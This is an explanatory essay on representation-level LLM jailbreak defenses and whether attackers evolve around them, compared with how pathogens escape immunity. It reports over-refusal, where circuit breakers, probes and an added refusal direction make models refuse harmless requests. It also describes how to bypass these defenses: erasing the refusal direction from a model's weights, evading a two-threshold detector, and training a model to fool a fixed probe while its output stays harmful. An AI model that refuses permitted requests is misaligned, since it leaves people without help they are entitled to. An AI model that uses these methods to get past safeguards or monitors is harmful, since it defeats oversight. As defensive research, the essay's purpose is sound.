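# Do safety defenses that act on a model's internal representations invite attackers to evolve around them?

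## What would it mean for attackers to evolve around a defense?

Representation-level defenses are safeguards for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They act on the numbers a model computes while it processes a request and generates an answer, whereas many other safeguards check only the words. Some, such as circuit breakers, a training method from 2024, change those numbers so that a harmful answer becomes incoherent partway through. Others only monitor the numbers and raise an alert when they match a harmful pattern. People can phrase a harmful request in endlessly many ways, but the model still has to represent what the request is about before it can answer, so a defender who monitors that representation can worry less about the phrasing.

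The fear is that attackers will adapt to each new defense by developing a way around it, much as viruses change under pressure from the immune system. Whether that description is fair depends on what "evolve" means here.

### From text to representations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, as *Curved Inference* (2025) describes. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then transforms the result at that one position. Both steps add to the list and do not replace it. In slightly simplified notation from *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026):

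h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the list of numbers at one position after layer ℓ. This list is the model's representation of the text at that layer. Researchers also call these numbers activations or hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text and starts again.

The open model Gaperon, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input. That makes it a natural place to look for signs of what a request is about.

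We can treat the 4,096 numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A probe is a small classifier that reads representations and scores them for a property such as harmfulness, which in effect draws a boundary through this space. Someone who attacks a chatbot can move the point only by changing the text they type, because the model's layers compute the point from that text. To evade a probe, they must find text whose point falls on the harmless side of the boundary but which still produces a harmful answer, and it is not obvious in advance how much such text exists.

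### Refusals and jailbreaks

A model trained only to predict text will continue a harmful passage as readily as any other, so developers add safety training. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes this as fine-tuning the model toward what users expect of a helpful and harmless assistant, and away from misuse. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they prefer. Refusal training is the part of safety training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

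Refusal training makes a model likely to refuse but does not necessarily remove the underlying ability. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the training that gave the model its abilities, so the model can interpret some inputs that do not trigger a refusal.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to withhold. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets this out formally. An attacker starts from a harmful request P that the model would refuse, applies some transformation T, and sends T(P). A judge then compares the model's answer with P rather than T(P), because the transformation may have changed the request so much that a faithful answer to it no longer serves the original purpose. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive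 Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) found this happening when it used one language model to attack another. Without an extra instruction, the attacking model drifted toward milder requests. The target complied with those, and the judge correctly scored the attack as a failure.

Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types, but a coarser division is enough here:

- People write attacks by hand, through trial and error.
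- An optimization algorithm searches for an input that makes a refusal unlikely, often with the help of gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output.
- A second language model writes an attempt, reads the reply and revises.
- The attacker spreads the attack over several turns of conversation, so that no single message carries all of it.

These overlap, and they differ greatly in how much effort they take. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that one well-known optimization method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens. They add that skilled people routinely do better than the automated methods.

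### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It depends on the defense, but also on the set of requests, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of tries. *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports a fall from 36.0% to 4.6% after adding a trained guard in front of a model. Another group had reported a similar fall, from 36.5% to 2.3%, but *Peer Pressure* draws no conclusion from the resemblance because that group had retrained the model itself and used different requests and a different judge. That group's figures were also for single-turn attacks, and against attacks over several turns the success rate had only dropped from 94.9% to 85.4%.

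Access matters even more for defenses that read or alter representations, because a white-box attacker has the model's weights and activations and can see the numbers the defense relies on. A black-box attacker sees only the model's replies. Nasr and colleagues also consider an intermediate case in which the attacker sees the model's output scores. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights has white-box access to it. Users of a commercial chatbot normally do not, although NIST notes that attacks found on an open model can carry over to closed ones.

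A static attack is fixed before the attacker knows about the defense, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that particular defense. Security researchers have insisted on this distinction since their earlier work on defending image classifiers, which tiny changes to a picture could fool. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published classifier defenses they examined, most of which had survived their designers' own attempts at adaptive attack. Five years later, Nasr and colleagues did much the same to twelve defenses for language models, with attack success rates above 90% for most. The majority of those defenses had near-zero rates in their original evaluations.

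However, an attack can be called "adaptive" even if it adapts very little. Bayoumi and colleagues use the term when the attacker gets up to ten tries and may revise between them, without being told which defense is in place. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the attack's success rate against their strongest defense from 9.7% to 45.0%. They then hid the replies, so the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed. On a sample of 100 requests, the attacker still succeeded on 41, compared with 48 when the replies were visible and 11 for the static attack. Most of the gain came from repeated attempts, and very little of it required learning anything about the defense.

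### When does a population of attacks evolve?

Biologists have a usable definition of evolution. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others in a given environment (unequal success). Offspring tend to share their parents' success (inheritance). While these conditions hold, Lewontin wrote, the population will change.

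Evolution in this sense doesn't require genes or even life. One of Lewontin's examples is a test tube of RNA molecules that an enzyme keeps copying. Copying errors produced a variant that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the resistant variant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, an hour of unchecked growth would multiply the ratio of resistant to ordinary RNA by about 40,000. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so resistance had no effect on growth.

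Lewontin also explicitly counts cultural inheritance, so jailbreaks can qualify. Piet and colleagues reconstructed ten months of their history from 2023, partly from archived copies of a website where people posted jailbreaks that could be combined with any harmful request. Users voted for the ones that worked, and the most popular rose to the top of the page. Posted jailbreaks varied, visitors copied them, and some did far better than others. (Votes are only a stand-in for use, since nobody counted how often people ran each one.) Selection can also operate inside a single attack. One of the methods Nasr and colleagues used is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates candidate prompts and searches among the results. But when an engineer studies one defense and builds one attack against it, "evolve" is a figure of speech, because there is no population.

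Meeting the three conditions also does not guarantee endless novelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples to Lewontin, including populations that meet all three conditions but do not change because selection keeps the mix of types stable.

In the immune comparison, a defense recognizes a particular feature of an attack, as an antibody recognizes part of a virus, and so favors attacks that lack that feature. On this view, defenses give rise to the attacks that defeat them, and the contest between attackers and defenders can never end.

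Some researchers take the comparison quite literally. Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, treat the jailbreak as a pathogen, the model as the body, and representations as the antigens that identify the pathogen. Their detector stores representations of past attacks and of harmless requests, checks which group a new request resembles more closely, and updates its memory with use. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R²AI*, want AI systems in general to acquire safety through continual exposure to attack, though they concede that organisms can tolerate individual failures, while a single failure of an advanced AI system might be irreversible. Both groups use immunity as a source of designs, which is reasonable, but a good design does not show that attackers respond to defenses as pathogens respond to antibodies.

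### Three claims that can come apart

"Such defenses invite attackers to evolve around them" bundles together at least three claims:

1. Attackers can get past these defenses (the bypass claim).
2. The defenses cause attacks that would not otherwise exist (the provocation claim).
3. The cycle repeats, round after round, without the attacker's costs rising (the cost claim).

The bypass claim is the easiest to test because it takes only one defense and one attack that works against it. Most published experiments test this claim, but people often cite them as if they settled the other two claims.

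The claim that a defense provokes attackers to evolve is about what would have happened without the defense, so testing it requires an undefended model for comparison. Where researchers have made that comparison, the results cast doubt on the claim. Nasr and colleagues broke several defenses that consist of extra instructions in the prompt, and saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defense and those that worked without it. In the experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues, the ten-try attacker succeeded against the undefended model on 74.3% of requests, compared with 34.0% for the static attack, a slightly larger increase than against their best defense. The attacker had no defense to evade on the undefended model, so that increase isn't evasion in any meaningful sense. These defenses all work on text. One that acts on representations could affect attackers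 differently, but finding out would require the same comparison.

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their jailbreak data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Nobody can have been evading the detector, because it did not exist in 2023, when people were writing and sharing those jailbreaks. The attacks changed for other reasons, perhaps including changes to the chatbots themselves, and the detector went out of date. To a defender, this looks exactly like attackers learning to get around a detector.

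Suppose a defense stops nine of every ten jailbreaks in circulation, and attackers all switch to the ones that still work. The population of jailbreaks in use has evolved by Lewontin's definition, because its makeup has changed. But the jailbreaks that still work existed before the defense was introduced. Biologists call variety already present in a population standing variation, and a defense that only shifts attackers toward it has not led them to create anything new.

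The claim about attacker effort needs the most evidence. It requires at least two rounds of defense and evasion, with a record of the resources the attacker used in each. Nasr and colleagues say they did not study how hard any defense is to break, and they assume an attacker with ample computing power. This approach is standard in security and sensible for testing whether a defense can fail, but it doesn't measure how much effort breaking the defense takes. Bayoumi and colleagues give a figure of about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics card, but only for a single round.

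The escape cost, meaning whatever an attacker gives up by evading a defense, includes money and computing time, but also a less useful answer or a greater chance of being caught. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) argues that an attacker who always succeeds but is trivial to detect is not strong, and that a defense that refuses half of all harmless requests is not useful. Defending can also make a model less useful. The layered defense that Bayoumi and colleagues tested raised false refusals on Qwen from 9.6% to 19.6%, on harmless prompts chosen to look harmful. But keeping a defense up to date can take little human effort. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own labels, with no further human labeling, its miss rate fell from 4% to 0.3% while it wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand. The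 attackers in that dataset were not trying to beat the detector, so this case favors the defender.

So the bypass claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the owner of the defense that stops nine jailbreaks in ten now closes the remaining gap. If the next working jailbreak takes a specialist a month to find, and the one after that takes a team a year, attackers have still bypassed the defense each time. But the defense did little to shape their attacks, and finding them took more work than most people who want a harmful answer will ever do. The resistant RNA shows that the opposite is also possible, since it escaped the inhibitor and lost no speed when the inhibitor was gone.

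## How do defenses reroute, suppress or watch internal features?

Every representation-level defense has to distinguish harmful internal activity from harmless activity. A defender can retrain the model, adjust its internal activations while it runs, or raise an alarm. Each approach presents attackers with a different obstacle.

Circuit breakers make a good starting point because several later designs build on them or use them for comparison.

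### Circuit breakers step by step

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues start with a model that already has refusal training. They freeze one copy as a reference and train another, with the aim of making its representations unlike the frozen copy's on harmful text while keeping them unchanged on all other text.

This training uses two sets of examples. For the harmful set, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers, then removed any that closely matched their test questions. In models that already refuse well, a harmful request triggers refusal, so the training would act on the wrong representations. For those models, they deleted the requests and kept the harmful answers. The second set, called the retain set, contains examples of behavior the model should keep: ordinary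 conversations, harmless requests that sound harmful and, for Meta's open model Llama-3-8B, proper refusals.

At each training step, both copies process the same text, and the training algorithm compares their representations at layers 10 and 20. For harmful text, the penalty is the rerouting loss:

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(original, new))

The cosine measures the angle between two representations, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

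Suppose a representation had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the frozen model represented some harmful text as (3, 4). If the trained copy represents the same text as (4, 3), the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. The loss is close to its maximum of 1, so training keeps changing the representation. At (4, −3), the cosine is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, so the loss is zero and the changes stop. Moving to the exact opposite, (−3, −4), would not lower the loss further, because ReLU turns the cosine of −1 into zero as well.

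The rerouting loss specifies what the new representation must stop resembling, but not where it should end up. In two dimensions, only one line is at right angles to (3, 4). In 4,096 dimensions, there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to any given one, and all of them satisfy the loss equally well. The loss doesn't constrain the representation's length either, and Zou and colleagues observed that lengths often grew dramatically once a circuit breaker had been triggered.

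For text in the retain set, the penalty is the straight-line distance between the two representations:

retain loss = ‖original − new‖

Here moving from (3, 4) to (4, −3) costs about 7.1, and only staying put costs nothing. The total loss at step t of T combines the two:

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and training ran for 150 steps. The rerouting loss therefore started with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with a weight of 0. Halfway through, the weights were 7.5 and 2.5, and by the end both were 5. Starting the retain loss at 0 makes sense because the trained copy is identical to the frozen one at first, so there is no damage to ordinary behavior to repair. The procedure took 20 minutes on one data-center graphics card.

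### The original results

Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten conditions, one of which was a plain request with no attack. Against a white-box optimization attack, the rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%. The highest remaining rate was 9.6%, down from 80.4%, for an attacker who could feed the model arbitrary numbers in place of words, which chatbot users cannot do.

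Ordinary performance barely changed. The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, went from 8.05 to 8.00, and the average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning went from 68.8 to 68.3. Circuit breakers did better than the main alternative at the time, adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it to refuse the attacks that worked. On another open model, Mistral-7B, adversarial training lowered the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 31.7% but also cut the MT-Bench score from 7.60 to 6.00. Circuit breakers lowered the success rate to 9.8% and the score only to 7.53.

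These results are from 2024 and cover small models and single-turn requests. Zou and colleagues chose their training settings using static attacks and ran the stronger attacks in standard form. Attackers who later adapted to the defense did far better.

### What happened to harmless requests

Zou and colleagues also tested whether the defense made the model refuse more harmless requests. It raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They considered this acceptable because Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

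A few days after the company Gray Swan released the code and models, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reported a much larger increase in refusals, from 4% to 38.5%, on or-bench-80k, a large set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

Both measurements can be right. Most people's requests are far from harmful, so a defense that wrongly refuses borderline requests will rarely affect them. If one request in a hundred resembles the prompts in OR-Bench, the defense adds about one refusal per 300 requests. A nurse asking about overdoses or a security engineer asking about malware would be refused far more often. The knowledge and reasoning tests showed almost no damage for the same reason, as mathematics problems and school science questions don't sound dangerous.

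The result on or-bench occurred even though training tried to prevent it by including harmless requests that sound harmful in the retain set. A defender can always leave attackers less room by treating a larger region of representation space as harmful, but the defense will also disrupt the harmless requests closest to that region.

### Other ways to retrain a model's representations

Circuit breakers grew out of an earlier method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). They aimed to remove knowledge, a more ambitious goal than blocking jailbreaks. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a stand-in for dangerous expertise, then tried to make models fail the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions while still passing general tests. They trained the models on research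 papers and code from those two fields, not on the questions themselves.

RMU also has a retain loss. The difference is in what it does with hazardous text. As Zou and colleagues describe it, RMU pushes the representation toward one fixed random direction, multiplied by a large constant:

forget loss = ‖new − α × random‖

If the random direction were (1, 0) and the constant 20, training would push the representation of every piece of hazardous text toward (20, 0), wherever it started. (An early version instead moved representations along the difference between prompts describing the model as a novice and as an expert.) The constant needs careful tuning. When Zou and colleagues tried the RMU loss on their own jailbreak data, training failed to converge, which is part of why they chose the cosine.

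Researchers still compare new methods with RMU. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs all features alike, whether or not they carry hazardous knowledge, and proposes a more selective version. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a newer method beat RMU on two models, which scored lower on hazardous questions and slightly higher on general knowledge than they did with RMU.

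Latent adversarial training takes a different approach. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, don't specify what a harmful representation should turn into. They attack the model from the inside and train it to behave well anyway. Each round has two steps:

1. Find a small change δ to the representations of the prompt, no longer than some limit ε, that makes a harmful answer likely.
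2. Adjust the model's weights so that it refuses even with δ in place.

In the two-number example, ordinary refusal training teaches the model to refuse at the point (3, 4). Latent adversarial training with a limit of 1 teaches it to refuse anywhere in a circle of radius 1 around that point. The hope is that an unfamiliar jailbreak will land inside the circle. This takes much less computation than searching for actual prompts, because an algorithm can adjust the numbers smoothly and doesn't have to find words that produce them. One earlier form of adversarial training that searched for prompts took over 700 times as much.

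On Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with similar training on the model's input embeddings, the numbers it looks up for each token. An attack in which a second language model rewrites the request succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after refusal training alone. General knowledge scores fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The attack rates may be overestimates, because manual checks found that in some cases most of the "successes" the automated judge counted were false. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand, though with some difficulty.

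*Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is designed for the case where some attacks get through. It adds a third kind of example to circuit breakers: answers that sound harmful and stay on topic but are useless. Training penalizes these "honeypot" answers less than real harmful ones, so a model that fails will tend to give a useless answer. An attacker who relies on an automated judge may not notice. Four common judges rated the honeypots harmful 84% to 95% of the time, about as often as real harmful answers, while human raters gave the honeypots 1.50 out of 4 for usefulness, compared with 3.38 for the real answers.

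Honeypots aim to raise the escape cost, a term borrowed from the study of pathogens, by giving the attacker an answer but making them work out whether it is any good. When Simko and colleagues added honeypots to circuit breakers on Qwen-3 8B and attacked the model, human ratings of how usable the answers were fell from 1.95 to 0.84. On Llama-3-8B, however, against an attacker that learned from its attempts, adding honeypots raised the average attack success rate from 47.4% to 54.6%. Simko and colleagues had chosen the training settings using a different kind of attack, and the settings didn't carry over to this one.

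### The refusal direction

A model's tendency to refuse also has a representation, and a surprisingly simple one. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and averaged the representations of each group. The refusal direction is the difference:

refusal direction = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

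They computed this difference for every layer and for several positions at the end of the prompt, then kept the direction that best controlled refusals on separate examples. Suppose the model's activations average (3, 4) on harmful instructions and (3, 1) on harmless ones. The refusal direction is (0, 3). Adding it to a harmless instruction at (3, 1) moves it to (3, 4), and the model should refuse. Erasing the direction sets the second number to zero, and the model should comply with anything.

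Both predictions held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When the direction was added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. Models that had refused nearly all harmful requests began to answer them once the direction was erased.

The finding helps attackers at least as much as defenders. Anyone with a model's weights can edit them so that the model can no longer represent the refusal direction. The edit requires no optimization or examples of harmful answers, but a black-box attacker can't make it. An edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests, or 22.6% when the prompt included the standard safety instructions.

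In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) plotted a model's representations of harmless requests, harmful requests and jailbreaks. In the deeper layers, the jailbreaks lay between the other two groups, as if each attack had moved a harmful request partway toward the harmless group. Their defense reverses this shift by adding a multiple of a "safety direction" to the representation while the model is running. Changing about 5% of the numbers in the representation, or roughly 205 out of 4,096, achieves nearly the full effect. Raising the multiple makes the model refuse more jailbreaks, but also more borderline requests.

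A defender would prefer to adjust a model's internal representations only when necessary, and *NeuroArmor* (2026) describes a way to do that. The defense compares the representation of a prompt with those of safe variants of it, and intervenes only when the two are far apart. The paper reports that choosing this threshold for harmless requests remains difficult.

Later research has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions differed, with safety refusals closer to each other than to refusals such as "I don't have that ability," but pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes other work that found families of directions that can control refusal, and a separate direction for harmfulness. According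 to that work, a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. If so, a defense that watches for harmfulness could detect jailbreaks that a defense watching for refusal would miss.

### Detectors

JBShield is a detector built on a similar distinction. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, argue that a jailbreak leaves two traces. The model still registers that the request is toxic, but it also registers something else, which they call the jailbreak concept, that tips it toward complying. They extract each concept from pairs of prompts:

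- The toxic concept is the main direction along which harmful prompts differ from harmless ones.
- The jailbreak concept is the main direction along which jailbreaks differ from plain harmful prompts.

For a new prompt, JBShield takes the representation at the last token, subtracts the average harmless representation and computes the cosine between the result and the toxic concept. It does the same for the jailbreak concept at a second layer, but subtracts the average harmful representation. It flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. If both thresholds were 0.4, for example, JBShield would flag a prompt with scores of 0.7 and 0.6 as a jailbreak but pass one with 0.7 and 0.1 as a plain harmful request, which the model should refuse on its own. When JBShield flags a prompt, a second component adds the toxic direction to the model's representations and subtracts the jailbreak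 direction.

Zhang and colleagues reported that the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 2% across five models and nine kinds of attack. The detector needed only 30 example jailbreaks to set up, but those examples came from the same attacks the researchers then tested. Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that the design assumes the defender knows which kind of attack is coming. The two-threshold rule also lets an attacker evade detection by lowering only one of the two scores, and Derya and Sunar broke the detector this way.

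JBShield looks for resemblance to known jailbreaks. Its proposed replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, looks for anything unusual, so it doesn't need example jailbreaks. It measures how closely a prompt's representations align with the refusal direction at several layers and positions, which produces 15 numbers. It then calculates how far these numbers are from those of ordinary prompts, both harmful and harmless, accounting for how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. The typical distance was 2.7 for ordinary prompts and 7.1 for the jailbreaks that had beaten JBShield.

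Probes are simpler than either. A linear probe multiplies each number in a representation by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. Training one requires only labeled examples and doesn't change the model. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), neural-network probes reading the final layer of an open model had F1 scores between 83% and 99% on three tests of harmful-content detection. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The probes were less than 0.2% of the model's size.

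Zou and colleagues trained probes and circuit breakers on the same examples and set the probes' thresholds so that all the defenses refused the same share of ordinary requests. On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate over five conditions was 32.6% with no defense, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural-network probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The linear probe thus achieved four-fifths of the circuit breakers' reduction by detecting harmful activity and stopping, without changing the model. However, these attackers didn't know about the probe, and Zou and colleagues expected one who did to have a much easier time.

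The probes in that comparison checked every token of the answer, and a single high score was enough to stop it, which made them prone to false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system designed for commercial use that smooths the scores so that only a run of high scores counts.

Two findings from 2026 are reasons for caution about probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful, and that a threshold chosen on one set of prompts didn't suit another. Probes, like circuit breakers, can evidently cause over-refusal. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared internal monitors with treating the model's own refusal as the alarm, which takes very little compute. Across 15 models, the monitors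 did no better at the same rate of false alarms. A probe is therefore most valuable where the model should have refused and didn't, and average detection scores are a poor measure of how it performs in those cases.

### Is the defense independent of the attack?

Zou and colleagues call circuit breakers "attack-agnostic," and their argument is the best reason to think that representation-level defenses could escape the usual cycle of patch and bypass. They argue that every successful attack ends with the model writing harmful text, which requires representations of that text's content. These representations depend on what the model is about to write, not on how the attacker prompted it, so disabling them stops all attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. Adversarial training, by contrast, mostly helps against attacks that resemble the ones in training.

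The second part of the argument is that a useful harmful answer takes hundreds of tokens, and the attacker has to keep the model complying throughout. Each token gives the defense another chance to interrupt.

The argument assumes that every successful attack must use the representations the defender found during training. That is a stronger claim than that harmful output requires some representation of harmful content, which is hard to deny. If the model could encode the same content in another region of its 4,096-dimensional space, and the later layers could still turn it into text, then rerouting the first region would not stop attacks that use the second.

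This argument doesn't apply to defenses built on the refusal direction. A model can write harmful text without any refusal activity, and a jailbreak succeeds when there is too little of it.

There is evidence for the assumption. Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers that included no attacks, and the protection carried over to a wide range of attacks. They also found that the model's representations diverged from those of the original model from layer 10 onward while it processed the opening words of a harmful answer, before it had written anything of its own.

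Other evidence suggests that models don't represent all harmful content in one place. When Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model was well protected in its own category and less so in others, especially when the training category was narrow, such as cybercrime. Better training examples may fix that gap, since a defender can list kinds of harm more easily than kinds of jailbreak.

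Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, found a problem that more categories wouldn't fix. In a model from which an earlier method had tried to erase harmful knowledge, successful jailbreaks mostly ran through middle-layer parameters that the erasure hadn't touched, then converged on the usual harmful pathway in the last layers. Different attacks did converge, as the attack-agnostic argument predicts, but only after taking different routes through the middle layers, where circuit breakers act. This evidence is indirect, because the study traced parameters rather than representations and the model had a different defense. The *JPU* method repeatedly attacks the model during training, traces the routes that successful attacks take and retrains those. Against a large mixture of jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate from 16.4% to 12.2%, compared with 14.8% for circuit breakers.

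The assumption can also fail in the defender's own training. Simko and colleagues warn that a model might learn to disguise its harmful representations without becoming much less likely to produce harmful text, so they added a direct penalty on the text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows something close to this. The researchers took a version of Llama-3-8B that no longer refused anything and trained it to get a harmless score from a probe. When the probe stayed fixed, the model's representations soon moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but its answers remained harmful. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, the model's behavior did improve. It rarely refused, but it tended to reinterpret harmful requests as innocent ones, as when it answered a request for instructions on making a weapon with a recipe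 for chicken fajitas.

No attacker was involved, and the training could change the model's weights, which gives far more freedom than writing a prompt. The fixed probe is still a clear case of harmful output persisting while the representation that was supposed to reveal it changed. The attack-agnostic argument doesn't establish how much of that freedom an attacker has with prompts alone, so that has to be tested.

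## How do pathogens escape immunity, and what stops them?

Pathogens easily meet Lewontin's three conditions for evolution, but some escape immunity far more readily than others. Mutation rate alone can't explain the difference. In *Co-dominant neutralizing epitopes make anti-measles immunity resistant to viral evolution*, Greaney, Welsh and Bloom (2021) compare influenza and measles, two RNA viruses with similarly high mutation rates. Influenza changes so quickly that manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine. But the measles vaccine descends from a virus that researchers isolated in 1954, and it still protects against every strain in circulation.

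Antibodies recognize a pathogen by small patches on its surface called epitopes, or simply targets. T cells recognize short fragments of the pathogen's proteins that infected cells display. Immune escape is a heritable change that lets the pathogen avoid this recognition. It matters only if a mutant with such a change arises and then spreads from host to host faster than the original.

### How many escape mutants arise?

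Suppose a host contains N pathogens, and each has a chance m of carrying a mutation that changes one target enough to avoid recognition. We should expect N × m escape mutants. Now suppose the immune system attacks k targets, any one of which is enough to stop the pathogen. A mutant has to change all of them. If the changes are independent, the chance of that is m multiplied by itself k times:

expected escape mutants = N × m^k

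For a realistic value of m, Clark and Sinn (2026), in *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus*, give an error rate of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per site each time the measles virus copies itself. With m = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives these numbers:

| Independent targets (k) | Mutants among 1 billion pathogens | Mutants among 1 million pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |

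If the expected number of double mutants is 0.1, about one infection in ten would contain one. Keeping the population a thousand times smaller makes escape mutants a thousand times rarer, but adding one independent target makes them 100,000 times rarer.

The formula applies to one host at one moment. Across a million people who each carry a billion viruses, we should expect one triple mutant, although it would still have to multiply and reach another host.

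It also assumes that a mutant gains nothing until it has changed every target. If changing one target helps a little, the pathogen can accumulate the changes one at a time instead of needing them all at once. The 10,000 single mutants will outgrow the rest, and once their descendants number a billion, about 10,000 of those will also carry the second change.

The assumption of independence matters even more, because three targets that share a weakness can be little better than one. Suppose a single mutation, with chance q, defeats all k targets at once, which biologists call cross-resistance. The expected number of escape mutants is then roughly N × (m^k + q). If q is 10⁻⁸, a thousand times rarer than an ordinary escape mutation, then with three targets and a billion pathogens we should expect ten mutants, compared with a millionth of one under the original formula.

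### When does an escape mutant spread?

A change that avoids recognition often damages something the pathogen needs. Say the original pathogen spreads at a rate of 1 among unprotected hosts. A share p of hosts is protected, and protection reduces the pathogen's spread by a fraction e. The mutant is unaffected by protection but spreads less well in every host, by an amount c. Averaged over all hosts, the two rates are:

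original = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − e) = 1 − pe

mutant = 1 − c

The mutant gains on the original when c < p × e, where c is the fraction by which escape reduces the mutant's spread, p is the share of hosts protected, and e is the fraction of the original's spread that protection blocks in those hosts. If e is 0.9 and c is 0.2, the mutant gains when p exceeds 0.2/0.9, or about 22% of hosts. With half the hosts protected, the original spreads at 55% of its rate in an unprotected population and the mutant at 80%, so the mutant takes over. With a tenth protected, the original spreads at 91% of that rate and the mutant disappears.

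This is a special case of a formula from *Pathogen evolution during vaccination campaigns*, in which Day, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) add up a variant's advantage in each kind of host:

s = (1 − p) × Δr(N) + p × Δr(P)

Here s is the variant's overall advantage, Δr(N) is its advantage in naive hosts (those without immunity), and Δr(P) is its advantage in primed hosts (those with immunity from infection or vaccination). In the simple version, the variant's advantage is −c in naive hosts and e − c in primed hosts, so s = pe − c.

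The formula also distinguishes two kinds of variant. A specialist does better than the original in primed hosts but worse in naive ones, so it spreads only once enough hosts have immunity. A generalist does better in both, so it spreads however many hosts are immune. The Delta variant of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, became more common in countries with low vaccine coverage as well as high, and Day and colleagues conclude that it would have become dominant even without vaccines.

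Only a comparison with unvaccinated hosts can distinguish adaptation to a vaccine from adaptation to the host, and Day and colleagues know of just one experiment that evolved a pathogen in both kinds of host. Researchers passed malaria parasites through 20 generations of either vaccinated or unvaccinated mice. Every line of parasites became better at replicating in both kinds of mice, so much of what looked like adaptation to the vaccine was adaptation to mice in general. The vaccine still held back every line.

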